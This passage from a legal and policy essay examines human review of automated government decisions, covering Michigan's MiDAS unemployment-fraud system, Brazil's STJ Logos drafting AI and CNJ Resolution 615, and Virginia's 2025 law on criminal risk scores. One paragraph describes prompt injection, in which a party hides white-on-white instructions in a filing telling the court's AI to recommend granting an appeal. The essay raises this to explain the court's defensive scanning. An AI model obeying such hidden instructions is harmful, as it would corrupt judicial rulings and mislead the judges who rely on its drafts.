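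The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 6,872 (47.5%) of the first 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. It attributed 72% of these reversals to original findings based on wages that it had averaged over a whole quarter.

Suppose a claimant earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven. If the agency spreads her $6,000 evenly over thirteen weeks, she appears to have earned about $460 in each week she claimed benefits, and to have hidden it. CSG had recommended averaging when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed averaging as proof that someone had worked while claiming benefits.

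An investigator who accepted averaged wages as proof would have confirmed the error, however carefully they read the file. The agency reversed only about 13% of the cases it had re-examined by then for all other reasons combined. It reversed the averaging cases when the employer did not supply a weekly breakdown, which was often, so some of those claimants may really have worked while claiming benefits.

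In another 15% of the reversals, staff contacted the claimant and obtained new information that an investigator could not have found in the file. The agency seems to have learned from this. A spokesman, quoted in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, said that staff now made every fraud determination and contacted the claimant or employer for more information if needed.

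The court record in Cahoo's case also suggests why staff involvement made so little difference. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same logic trees as the software, and those required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to answer the questionnaire. The judge rejected the contractors' argument that the plaintiffs had no injury to sue over because MiDAS had not decided their cases entirely by itself. The ruling settled only that the plaintiffs could bring their claim, but its reasoning applies wherever an official must reach the same result as a program, because the official's involvement then adds nothing. Automation bias need not have played any part, since these employees were following instructions.

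Even the agency could not always tell whether a person had been involved. MiDAS marked each step it carried out automatically as "batch" in its log. The agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, but the steps that issued and closed those findings were marked "batch". They took place seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Mendyk had not answered the agency because it wrote to her old address. She admitted reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake.

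Michigan's legislators responded with a law that, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016), bars the agency from imposing a penalty because of a "computer identified discrepancy" unless a person there has examined evidence of a wilful or intentional violation. The House passed the bill 108 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, and the governor signed it on 31 December 2016. This wording is stronger than a bare requirement of human involvement, since an employee who enters a fraud finding only because a questionnaire went unanswered has hardly examined evidence of intent.

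### Bauserman: the right to sue for damages

Grant Bauserman was entitled to all the benefits he received. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested in time through the agency's website. The agency passed the protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, with the protest still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings against him "null and void", and it later returned his money. He had done everything a claimant is supposed to do, but the appeal system was too slow to stop the seizure. More than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge in April 2015, according to an audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

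His lawsuit led to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He and another claimant, Teddy Broe, relied on the due process clause of the state constitution, which forbids the state from taking property without due process. They alleged that the agency had given them neither meaningful notice nor an opportunity to be heard. They said that the questionnaires did not explain why the agency suspected fraud, and that many people never received them. Federal law lets a state collect fraud debts from federal tax refunds only after it gives people 60 days to present evidence and considers what they send. The plaintiffs said that MiDAS allowed for neither step.

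The agency had asked the courts to dismiss the claim without a trial, so the judges had to assume that these allegations were true and did not decide whether they were. They held, by four votes to three, that the allegations, if proven, were enough for a due process claim. The case went back to the trial court. The ruling concerned notice, hearing and compensation, and did not create a right to a human decision. An agency that sent clear notices and held real hearings before collecting might comply with the ruling even if software made the first finding.

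The court specifically held for the first time that people could recover money from the state for a breach of Michigan's constitution. It made two exceptions, one where the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, and one where another branch has provided an adequate remedy, meaning one that protects the right at least as well. The ordinary benefit appeal was not adequate, because the plaintiffs were challenging the way the agency had taken their property, not asking for a ruling on their benefits. Both men could still sue even though they had already got their money back.

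Justice Viviano, joined by Justice Zahra, objected that only the legislature may create a right to damages. Justice Clement would have kept the existing test, which no party had asked the court to replace, and thought the plaintiffs failed it. A strict six-month deadline also limited the remedy. The same court had held in 2019 that the claim arises when the agency takes the property, not when it issues the fraud finding. Under that rule Bauserman and Broe had filed in time, but a third plaintiff had not and lost his claim.

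New Zealand's courts have considered whether an agency can escape review by calling an automated output mechanical. Allan Yorston found that the Ministry of Justice's computer-generated report of his convictions gave wrong dates, because the software replaced each conviction date with the date of sentence. The High Court held that producing the report was "essentially mechanical" and not open to judicial review. The Court of Appeal of New Zealand disagreed in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026). It held that the ministry exercises executive power when it produces such reports, that courts must be able to review this, and that the ministry, which runs the system, appears to have ultimate responsibility for its accuracy. It dismissed the appeal because the ministry had already corrected the errors, and it left open how far such review should go. The Supreme Court of New Zealand refused a further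 appeal in July in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026). In *Automation under review* (2026), the law firm Simpson Grierson treats the ruling as a warning about AI-driven decisions, which seems a fair reading of the principle, although the case concerned an ordinary database error.

### How other benefit systems fail

Michigan was an extreme case, but its faults were not unusual. Gules-Guctas (2025), in *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, analysed 71 federal and state court dockets (the official files of lawsuits) in which people contested algorithm-based decisions on disability, unemployment and nutrition assistance. The study traces wrong outcomes to the translation of statutes into computer logic, where flawed data, poor design choices or the system's inherent limits can each make the program depart from the law.

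MiDAS had all of these faults. Its quarterly wage figures could not show which weeks someone had worked. The rule that silence meant fraud was a design choice. And refining the logic trees could not have established what a claimant intended.

The study gives evidence of how these systems go wrong, but its sample of lawsuits cannot show how often they do. People rarely sue over a system that works, and many who are harmed cannot find a lawyer.

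A well-known example of a faulty translation comes from Arkansas, which hired a software company in 2016 to automate the assessment of disabled patients' needs. The resulting algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", according to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*. The entry was accurate, but anyone who had met the patient would have understood why. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes how programmers put wrong rules into benefit systems, more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose.

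Gules-Guctas concludes that these errors are a governance problem and that agencies need coordinated legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of fixes after the fact. Michigan's averaging rule supports this. An official who reviews one case at a time can notice that a letter is missing, but may have no authority to question a formula that the agency applies to everyone, so somebody has to check the rule itself before the system goes into use. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that the most effective way to limit harm is to consider whether an algorithm is appropriate for the task in the first place.

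### Merit staffing and the pressure of deadlines

The United States already has rules meant to keep officials in charge of benefit decisions. Merit-staffing requirements reserve certain decisions in programmes such as unemployment insurance and food assistance for civil servants whom the state hires on merit rather than for their political connections. Ho and colleagues trace these requirements to the origins of the programmes. The requirements were meant to make procedures fair and keep politics out of individual cases.

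States must also process claims on time, and they cannot always do so while having a civil servant decide each one. During the pandemic, some state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42% from 2020 to 2021. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants across the country waited over a month for their benefits. Under such conditions, an agency that has a civil servant decide each claim will miss its deadlines, but automating the work may break the staffing rules. Delay also harms the people the rules protect, who may not be able to wait a month without wages.

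According to Ho and colleagues, some federal regulations require merit staff to make benefit determinations while others require states to outsource technology, and it is unclear which of these rules apply to an automated determination. States have experimented anyway, first with fraud detection, then with chatbots, and now with tools that help decide claims. One state claimed that its system had "taught itself" all the eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog within a month.

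Ho and colleagues argue that an agency probably violates due process if it adopts AI without first evaluating it. They build on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a U.S. Supreme Court case under which courts consider the risk that a procedure will wrongly deprive someone of a benefit. An agency can judge that risk only if it measures the errors of both its software and its staff.

Michigan's experience strongly supports their proposal. If officials had called a few hundred flagged claimants before the launch, they would very probably have found that most had not intended fraud. Requiring merit staff alone would not have revealed this, because it determines only who makes the decision. A civil servant who applied the logic tree to an unanswered questionnaire would apparently have complied with that requirement.

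## Brazil's higher courts: AI drafts on appeals and the judge's duty to revise them

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) uses AI to help draft its rulings on appeals. A justice is still responsible for every ruling, and national rules call for judges to supervise the software and correct its drafts, whereas Michigan's software issued most fraud findings by itself. The court has 33 justices and issued 781,783 decisions in 2025. A petitioner who wrongly loses there has very few ways left to correct the error. The court is the closest real case to the invented tribunal whose judge signed a rejection without opening the file.

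### How an appeal reaches the court

A man who sues his health insurer for refusing to pay for an operation may lose before a trial judge and again before his state's court of justice. If he believes the state court misread a federal statute, he can file a special appeal (*recurso especial*) to the STJ, whose main task is to make courts across Brazil read federal law the same way. The state court first checks whether the appeal meets the admission requirements. If it refuses to admit the appeal, he can challenge that decision with an *agravo em recurso especial*, which must answer the state court's reasons.

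The STJ then does its own screening. A unit that supports the court's president picks out appeals it considers inadmissible, and the president can reject them before they reach any other justice. The remaining cases go to a reporting justice, who can decide many of them alone. If the president or the reporting justice rejects the man's appeal, he can challenge that decision through an internal appeal, which normally goes to a panel of justices.

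The STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2026), a management report on the two years to August 2026, counts a record 508,666 new cases in 2025, across all classes of case, including habeas corpus petitions. Appeals against a refusal of admission accounted for about 63% of the 3,740 meetings the president's office held with lawyers between September 2024 and July 2026. This only roughly indicates these appeals' share of the caseload, because lawyers may seek meetings more often in some kinds of case than in others.

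The screening unit has kept more than 250,000 cases from going further since August 2024. According to the STJ, panels upheld 98.47% of its refusals up to March 2026, and very few petitioners challenged a refusal. The high rate of upheld refusals is some evidence that the screening works, but the panel starts from the president's reasons, so it may miss a document that the first reader missed.

A 2026 amendment to the court's internal rules may weaken this check. Under a regulation the court has yet to issue, the president's office will be able to decide internal appeals against the president's own refusals without sending them to the justices' chambers. The court has also built an AI tool for admissibility. It named the staff responsible for the project in January 2025 (STJ, 2025) and delivered the last functions in June 2026. The 98.47% figure predates the finished tool, so it does not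 measure the accuracy of refusals made with the tool's help.

### What STJ Logos produces and who sees it first

The STJ launched its generative AI system, STJ Logos, in February 2025. Logos analyses case files and helps draft rulings. Staff can ask it questions about a case in a chat, search the court's past decisions in ordinary language and have it correct grammar. The court developed the system itself and runs it in an environment it controls and monitors.

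Each justice's chambers can write their own prompts, or instructions for the software, and share them with other chambers. Sharing can spread a bad prompt as quickly as a good one. If a prompt leads Logos to wrongly treat a certain kind of argument as a dispute about facts, which the STJ does not reopen in a special appeal, every chamber that copies the prompt may reject good appeals for the same reason. Michigan's averaging rule did similar damage because everyone applied it.

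A clerk probably sees the AI draft before the justice does. The court trains chambers staff to build and refine prompts for drafting, and it has set the size of each chamber at 38 staff. A clerk would therefore usually run the prompt, correct the result and pass it to the justice, who can sign it, change it or send it back. The justice may then be unable to tell which sentences the clerk wrote and which the clerk left unchanged from the AI draft.

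Since October 2024 the court has called on trial judges from around the country to help clear its backlog. Up to 350 have served at a time, and about 200 do now. They work remotely while continuing to run their own courts, and must meet production targets. They have written more than 210,000 draft decisions and votes, and the number of cases awaiting a first ruling fell from 190,869 to 74,718. These judges are legally trained and can read the case file, but the justice who signs a draft still has to decide whether to rely on the judge who wrote it.

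The STJ reports that its staff drafted 261,117 decisions using Logos's main features between February 2025 and June 2026. It also compared the first half of 2024, before Logos, with the first half of 2026, and found about 25% more decisions in chambers that used Logos for at least a quarter of their drafts. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the software, because over the same two years the court also brought in the temporary judges and appointed 214 new staff, who filled most of the open posts in chambers. A fairer test would compare chambers that used Logos heavily with those that used it little, over the same months and with the same extra help.

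The court has trained more than 1,100 staff in the use and risks of AI, and some of the courses are compulsory. The May 2026 minutes of its technology committee, the STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026), record further training and a plan to collect users' suggestions. The STJ's August minutes, published under the same title (2026), record that 32 classes for chambers had finished in May and June, and that the committee wanted to extend Logos to administrative units.

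Neither set of minutes records a check of how often the drafts are wrong, and the management report's account of Logos gives no error rate. The committee did discuss the danger of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the software inside a document. A party could put white text on a white page telling the software to recommend granting the appeal. The court now uses some of its new AI machines to look for such text, which is sensible because even a judge who reads the page carefully would not see it.

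### Victor and MarIA at the Supreme Federal Court

Questions about Brazil's constitution go by a similar route to a different court, the Supreme Federal Court (STF). Victor, a joint project of the STF and the University of Brasília, sorts these appeals. It is meant to link each one to a constitutional question that the STF settles once for all similar cases. Peixoto (*Direito e Inteligência Artificial*, 2020) coordinated the project's academic side. Victor does not propose a ruling, but its label can influence one. If it files an appeal under the wrong question, the court may apply the answer to a question the petitioner never raised. To catch this error, a reviewer has to compare the ground of appeal with the assigned question, which takes less time than checking a full draft.

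In December 2024 the STF launched MarIA, which generates text. Itabira Online, a regional news site, reported in February 2025 that the court was at first using it only to summarise votes and reports, although it could also suggest responses to some initial petitions. In a Brazilian ruling, the report recounts the case before the judge gives reasons. If the software leaves an argument out of the report, the judge may never address it in the reasons.

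A University of Brasília dissertation by Silva suggests that a justice cannot spot a bad AI draft by its form. Silva compared ten rulings by individual STF justices on criminal appeals with ten that AI generated from the same material, and found that they were similar in structure. The sample was small, and the study examined language, so it doesn't show whether the AI rulings were correct.

### What Resolution 615 requires of the judge

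The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration and discipline of Brazil's courts, first regulated AI in its *Resolução nº 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020). It wrote those rules mainly for case-management software. In a case opened in 2023, someone challenged the use of ChatGPT to write judicial acts. The CNJ rejected the challenge because the challenger identified no specific act, and noted that a working group was already studying the subject. The CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) replaced the 2020 resolution and took effect 120 days after publication.

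Neither resolution governs the STF, because the CNJ has no authority over that court or its justices, as the STF held in 2005. MarIA and Victor are therefore subject only to whatever rules the STF sets for itself, while the CNJ's rules apply to Logos.

Article 10 of the 2025 resolution bans software whose proposals people cannot review or change. It also bans tools that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict reoffending as a basis for judicial decisions, which would seem to exclude many of the risk scores that American courts use.

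Articles 19 and 20 set out the central duty. Generative AI may be used only to assist, not to decide cases autonomously without the judge's guidance, interpretation, verification and revision. The judge remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it, so a judge who signs a ruling with an invented citation is responsible for that citation, whether a person or the AI introduced it.

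Article 4 defines nineteen terms, but none of these four. On an ordinary reading, guidance means telling the software what to write, interpretation means working out what its answer means, and revision means correcting the text. Verification is the most demanding because, unlike revision, it requires the judge to compare the draft with other documents. In the insurance case, those would include at least the state court's refusal and the man's reply to it, and often the ruling he is trying to overturn.

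This duty may not cover Logos, because article 19 applies it to tools that judges and staff subscribe to privately and article 20 to tools that courts buy, whereas the STJ built Logos itself. Article 20 would probably still apply if Logos runs on a language model that the court obtains from a company. Otherwise the court has to rely on articles 32 to 34, which cover all AI systems in the courts. Under these articles, systems must permit detailed review, require human supervision and let the competent judge change any output "where applicable". A competent authority must always examine the output and make the final decision. The result is close to that of articles 19 and 20, but most of the requirements concern how the court builds the system rather than what the judge does with a particular draft.

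#### Risk classes

An annex classifies uses of AI as high or low risk. Concluding how the law or a precedent applies to particular facts is high risk, and so is weighing evidence in disputed cases. Producing supporting text for a ruling is low risk if the judge supervises it, settles the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits.

The same draft can therefore fall into either class, and nothing in its text shows which. If a justice decides that the man's appeal fails and asks Logos to write up the decision, the use is low risk. If a clerk asks Logos whether the appeal should fail and the justice sees only the finished text, the use is high risk because the legal conclusion came from the software.

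A court that uses a high-risk system must carry out a public impact assessment, keep automatic records where technically possible, document the degree of human supervision and submit to regular audits. A low-risk system needs only periodic monitoring and review. Although a national committee can overrule it, each court classifies its own tools, so a court with a large backlog has a reason to describe its tool as a low-risk writing aid.

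### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CNJ had proposed stricter rules in September 2024.

| Subject | Draft of September 2024 | Resolution 615 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the parties that AI helped write a ruling | Compulsory footnote in the ruling | The judge chooses; the court's internal system records it automatically |
| Judges' private AI subscriptions | Banned unless a CNJ committee authorises them | Allowed, with conditions, if the court offers no tailored tool |
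| Generative AI that a court contracts, for high-risk purposes | Banned | Banned only if the tool is private or external to the judiciary |
| Human supervision at every stage | A general principle | The same principle, with an exception for auxiliary tools, including decision support |
| Breaking the rules | Investigation and, where appropriate, punishment | Monitoring "without disciplinary character"; the committee may inform the competent body |

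The provision on punishment came from the 2020 resolution, so the final text is more lenient on this point than the rules it replaced. The footnote was already gone by December 2024, when another CNJ draft left disclosure up to the judge. That draft required judges who subscribed privately to an AI tool to report it to the local inspectorate, which oversees judges' conduct, but the final text has them report it to their court.

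Courts must still tell the public in plain language that they use AI and that its proposals are not binding, but they can do so through general notices and guides. The man with the insurance case may learn that the STJ uses Logos but never find out whether it drafted the ruling against him. When the CNJ voted on the rules in February 2025, a councillor promised that no one would be judged by a robot, according to Itabira Online, but petitioners have no way to check this in their own cases.

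There are reasons to let judges decide whether to disclose their use of AI. If every ruling prepared with AI had to carry a footnote saying so, the footnote would soon become routine, and losing parties might attack it instead of the judge's reasons. Clerks have also drafted rulings for decades without a footnote. But a party who knows that a clerk helped can assume the clerk read at least some of the case file, and that assumption may be wrong for AI.

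The automatic records could partly make up for the missing footnote. They exist for statistics, monitoring and possible audits, and the bar association, prosecutors and public defenders are entitled to see audit and monitoring reports. But the record required for every AI-assisted ruling shows only that someone used AI. It would be far more useful if it also had to show whether the judge opened the state court's refusal and whether the judge changed the draft.

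Courts must also report adverse events to the national committee within 72 hours of identifying them. These include incidents that harm the service the courts provide. A wrongly rejected appeal could well qualify, but a court can report it only if somebody notices the mistake and traces it to the software.

Despite the weaker sanctions, a judge who never checked a draft could still face discipline under other laws on judges' conduct, and the committee can pass a case on. Someone would first have to prove that the judge hadn't checked the draft, and the market agencies in the Morgan litigation failed because of the same difficulty.

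### Minutes available for each decision

Official figures allow a rough estimate of how long a justice could spend on each decision. A justice who worked eight hours a day, 220 days a year, and did nothing but review drafts would have 1,760 hours, or 105,600 minutes, a year. The real review time must be lower, since justices also attend sessions, meet lawyers and write some rulings themselves.

| What the justices would have to review | Number per justice per year | Minutes for each |
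|---|---|---|
| All 781,783 decisions of 2025, among 33 justices | 23,690 | 4.5 |
| The same, without about 130,000 cases a year closed by screening, among 30 chambers | 21,700 | 4.9 |
| One decision for each of the 508,666 new cases, among 33 justices | 15,400 | 6.9 |

The second row assumes one decision per screened case and 30 chambers, the number implied by the report's average of 8,333 screened cases per chamber. None of the rows accounts for panels, in which several justices are supposed to consider the same case.

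A justice reading at an ordinary pace could read about 1,100 words in four and a half minutes. That is enough for a short ruling but leaves no time to read the state court's refusal or the petitioner's reply. Nevada planned slightly more time, five minutes, for its unemployment referees.

The answer is more favourable if we count only the drafts that staff made with Logos. Staff made 261,117 of these over seventeen months, or about 25 per justice per working day. At ten minutes each, a justice would need just over four hours a day to review them, which is possible. But the court issues about 108 decisions per justice per working day, so this would leave under three minutes for each of the other 83. A justice could therefore check AI drafts properly only by giving less attention to everything else, including drafts written by people.

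To spend twenty minutes on every decision, the court would need about 148 justices. With its 33 justices, it would have to cut its output to roughly 174,000 decisions a year, or 22% of its 2025 total.

### Can the court keep the rule?

At their current caseload, the justices cannot meet the duty to verify if it is read strictly. Herman Benjamin, the STJ's outgoing president, comes close to conceding this in the management report, where he writes that the volume is worrying because it harms the court's ability to do its job satisfactorily. By his account, France's two equivalent courts have around 200 judges each and decide 10,000 to 20,000 cases, while India's 34 justices issue about a thousand decisions. He blames a system that lets people bring almost any ruling from 33 lower courts to the STJ, and argues that only a structural change will help.

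That change has begun. A 2026 law makes an appeal admissible only if it raises a federal question of sufficient relevance, and the court is adapting its internal rules. The filter could reduce the number of drafts to review, but somebody must decide which appeals pass it. If the court used software for that first sorting, the need for review would move to an earlier stage, where a petitioner has even less material with which to show an error.

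The court can also reply that an average is misleading, because many appeals raise the same question. Once the justices have settled that question properly, they need only confirm that each later appeal belongs to the group. Between August 2024 and July 2026 the court decided 139 such questions under its procedure for repeated appeals, and in May 2026 its technology committee discussed grouping cases by theme automatically. This is the court's best argument, since a few minutes may be enough to see that an appeal about a bank charge is the same as a thousand others. The risk is to an appeal that resembles the group but differs in a single fact, like the hospital letter in the invented tribunal, because the justice has to look at the file to find that fact.

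Another possible defence is that the staff can check the drafts. The court has about 1,250 staff, 38 in each of 33 chambers. If they did nothing else, they could spend close to three hours on each decision, which is enough time to check a draft against the file. Morgan allowed subordinates to sift evidence, and courts everywhere depend on clerks. Under the CNJ's text, however, the duty to revise falls on the judge. Delegation also works only if the clerk reads the file, and the time saved by Logos may come from that reading. If a chamber produced 25% more decisions in the same hours, it would spend a fifth less time on each.

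Training, the court's other safeguard, addresses problems reported in an earlier survey of Brazilian judges. *Sob Controle do Usuário* (2022) found that the great majority did not know the terms of the 2020 resolution, did not feel prepared to supervise AI tools and had taken no training for it in the previous three years. The survey predates Logos and covered judges generally, so it does not describe the STJ's chambers today. Courses can teach clerks what mistakes to look for, but they don't give justices more time to review drafts.

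The rule would be easier to keep and to enforce if the court varied the depth of review. A justice could confirm the grouping in routine cases and open the file whenever a petitioner claims that his case is different. To test this arrangement, the court could pick 400 Logos drafts at random each year and have experienced staff decide those cases without seeing the drafts. If 5% of the drafts were wrong, the court could estimate the error rate at between about 3% and 7%. At three hours a case, the test would take 1,200 hours, which is less than one clerk's working year.

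## Virginia's 2025 statute: how the wording of a duty to review changed

Brazil's rules require judges to verify and revise the drafts that software writes. American courts have longer experience with risk scores, which a judge can read in seconds. In 2025 Virginia passed a law on how judges and other officials may use such scores in criminal cases. The bill went through four versions in three months, and the version that became law requires the least of judges.

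### Loomis and the COMPAS score

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare him with a larger group. It then rates three risks from one to ten: that he will reoffend before trial, that he will reoffend at all, and that he will reoffend violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

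The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and his history under supervision, when ruling out probation. Loomis received consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds. First, defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he could not test the score because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret. Second, defendants have a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS describes groups. Third, the program took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that a sentencing judge did not know whether COMPAS compared a defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

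The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had the same copy of the report as the judge, so he could check the 21 listed answers about his past, such as his number of arrests (twelve), but not how the program weighted them. The court also reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a program that ignored sex would misjudge both.

It took the objection about groups more seriously. Wisconsin's own corrections department explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never been violent. The department expects its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases.

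Research on the accuracy of COMPAS was also mixed. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin.

The court therefore let judges consider a COMPAS score, on these conditions:

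- The judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- The score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- Any background report with a score must carry written cautions about the tool. These cover its secret method, its reliance on group data, possible racial disparities, the missing Wisconsin study and the fact that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

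Loomis's sentence stood, largely because the trial judge later said that it would have been exactly the same without the score. That statement is weak evidence, since it comes from the person whose decision was under challenge, and people affected by automation bias may not notice the bias.

The condition about independent factors is also easier to meet than it sounds, because COMPAS scores depend mostly on criminal history, which a sentencing judge can always cite separately. The score largely repeated the other factors that the trial judge said it had reinforced.

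Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider a score but may not rely on it. That distinction is hard to enforce because it depends on the judge's thinking. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record, where a higher court could check the discussion. She also thought the court was wrong to refuse a brief from Northpointe, since neither side's lawyer could say much about how COMPAS worked.

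### Four versions of House Bill 1642

Virginia's bill was at first close to Abrahamson's position. Cliff Hayes, a Democratic delegate from Chesapeake, filed it on 3 January 2025. As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) required a "qualified human decision maker" to review and approve each recommendation or prediction before anyone used it to make or inform a final decision. The bill covered pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole, among other purposes. The written record had to include the recommendation and the reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting it.

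This draft did not define "qualified" or require the reviewer to be the official who would make the decision. A probation officer could perhaps have approved the scores before they reached the judge.

Two weeks later a House committee replaced the whole text. Its substitute, also headed *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), dropped the duties to review and record. It allowed a recommendation to inform a decision but not to be its sole basis, and it required a human to make the final decision. The list of covered decisions no longer mentioned sentencing, perhaps by accident. The House passed this version 97 to 0, according to BillSponsor's bill-tracking page, *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025).

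A Senate committee rewrote the bill again in February. Its substitute, also titled *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), restored the reference to sentencing and specified that decisions had to be made by "the judicial officer or other person charged with making such decision". It kept the ban on decisions based solely on a recommendation and made the use of any "tool, recommendation, or prediction" subject to any challenge or objection that the law permits. Both houses passed this wording, and the Virginia General Assembly's *HB 1642* (2025) is the copy that went to the governor.

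Governor Glenn Youngkin returned the bill on 24 March with amendments, which both houses accepted on 2 April with no votes against. The amended bill became the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2025 as section 19.2-11.14 of the state code. It still leaves each decision to the officer charged with making it, but it replaces the ban on relying solely on a recommendation with the sentence "No such decision shall be made without the involvement of a human decision-maker." A defendant may still challenge the use of a tool's recommendation or prediction, but the clause no longer lists the use of the tool itself as a separate ground.

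### A judge who spends one minute on the score

Suppose a Virginia judge must decide whether to keep a man in jail until his trial. A program rates him at high risk of missing court, mainly because he has missed two court dates before. Records in his file show that he was a hospital patient on both days. The judge reads the score and thinks about it for a minute, but does not open the records before ordering him held.

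| Version | Does the judge comply? | What the defendant could prove |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | Only if someone qualified approves the score and records why | That the record is missing, or that the recorded reason conflicts with the hospital records |
| As passed by the House, then by both houses | Yes, unless the score was the only basis for the decision | Very little, unless the judge said that the score alone settled the matter |
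| As enacted | Yes | No breach of the human-involvement rule, even if the judge admits to following the score alone |

Even the first version set no minimum time for review. The judge could have written "I accept the score because he has missed court twice" and finished within a minute. But the man's lawyer could then have used the hospital records to challenge that stated reason. The first version also required a reason whether the judge agreed or disagreed with the score, so it would not have discouraged overrides in the way Nevada's plan might.

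Under the "sole basis" versions, a judge could have complied by considering almost anything besides the score, such as the criminal charge or a remark by the prosecutor. The man would have had to prove that the judge considered nothing else, and the Morgan litigation showed how hard that is. A judge who said in court that the score decided the case would still have violated these versions.

The enacted law does not prohibit even what that judge did, because the judge is human and was involved in the decision. The man's best remaining argument is that the judicial officer must "make" the decision, and that a judge who adopts a score without considering the evidence has not made one. This resembles the reasoning in Morgan, but that case depended on a statute that required a full hearing, and the judge here read the score and chose to follow it. The man would probably do better to ignore the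 section and use the hospital records to argue that he is likely to come to court.

None of the four versions set a consequence for breaking the rule. Michigan's 2016 law is more useful to the person affected because it specifies that an official must examine evidence of intent before imposing a fraud penalty. A similar rule for bail could have required the judge to look at why the man missed court.

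### Why the wording changed

Hayes said on public radio that the bill would prevent over-reliance on tools that often have biases and lack transparency (WVTF, *State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025). He told Pope (2025), in *How should Virginia courtrooms handle artificial intelligence?*, that nobody would make these decisions with AI "without human intervention". He said this before the governor's amendment, but the phrase is closer to the governor's wording than to his own first draft. Ryan McDougle, the Senate's Republican leader, compared the danger to the film *Minority Report*, where the authorities act on predictions about people instead of on what they have done. A rule that only requires human involvement would not have stopped the film's police officers, because they are human.

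These statements explain why legislators wanted a law but not why the House committee removed the duty to review and record. The added work is a plausible reason, since judges would have had to write a rationale for every score in every bail hearing.

The governor's reasons are also unclear. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), a staff summary for legislators, calls the new wording "clarifying language regarding a human decision-maker". That may fit the sentence he added, since "person" in a statute can include a company and specifying a human could be useful. But it does not explain why he deleted the ban on relying solely on a recommendation.

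Youngkin's general view of AI regulation may help explain his amendment. He had just vetoed another AI bill on the ground that existing safeguards could deal with the problems, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes*. The National Court Reporters Association, which published the article, had lobbied his office on both bills. Its lobbyist described the amendment as a recommendation to require human oversight, although the bill Youngkin received already left every decision to the responsible official.

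According to the staff summary, the governor also removed the provision that made the use of a tool itself open to challenge. This probably makes little practical difference, because a lawyer who objects to a score can still argue that the program behind it is unreliable. Both versions protected only challenges that the law already allowed. But Loomis mainly objected to the tool itself, and the earlier wording would have been more helpful to a Virginia defendant with the same objection.

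### Virginia's courts since the law took effect

The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) still had the enacted wording in June 2026. No court seems to have published a ruling on the section, although lawyers may have raised it in bail hearings that produced no written opinion. BillSponsor's summary may mislead people who look up the law, because it still describes the ban on using a recommendation as the sole basis for a decision, which is no longer in the text.

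The Supreme Court of Virginia has imposed stricter duties for a different kind of software, generative AI. Its *Rules for Generative AI Use* (2024, amended May 2025) apply to everyone under the chief justice's administrative authority. Users must verify that AI-generated content is accurate and complete. They may not rely on it as their only source or assume it is true or unbiased. Before using any generative AI tool, they must watch a training video and certify that they will follow the rules.

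The court has approved two legal research products, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-assisted research. To use any other tool, staff need permission from their supervisor, if they have one, and they may not enter information that could identify a case. This means a judge may not paste a case file into an ordinary chatbot to get a summary. The rules also ban DeepSeek's applications and quote the operative part of section 19.2-11.14. On its website, Virginia's Judicial System adds that it does not authorise AI systems that make decisions without a human decision-maker. That statement also covers civil cases, while the statute is limited to criminal justice.

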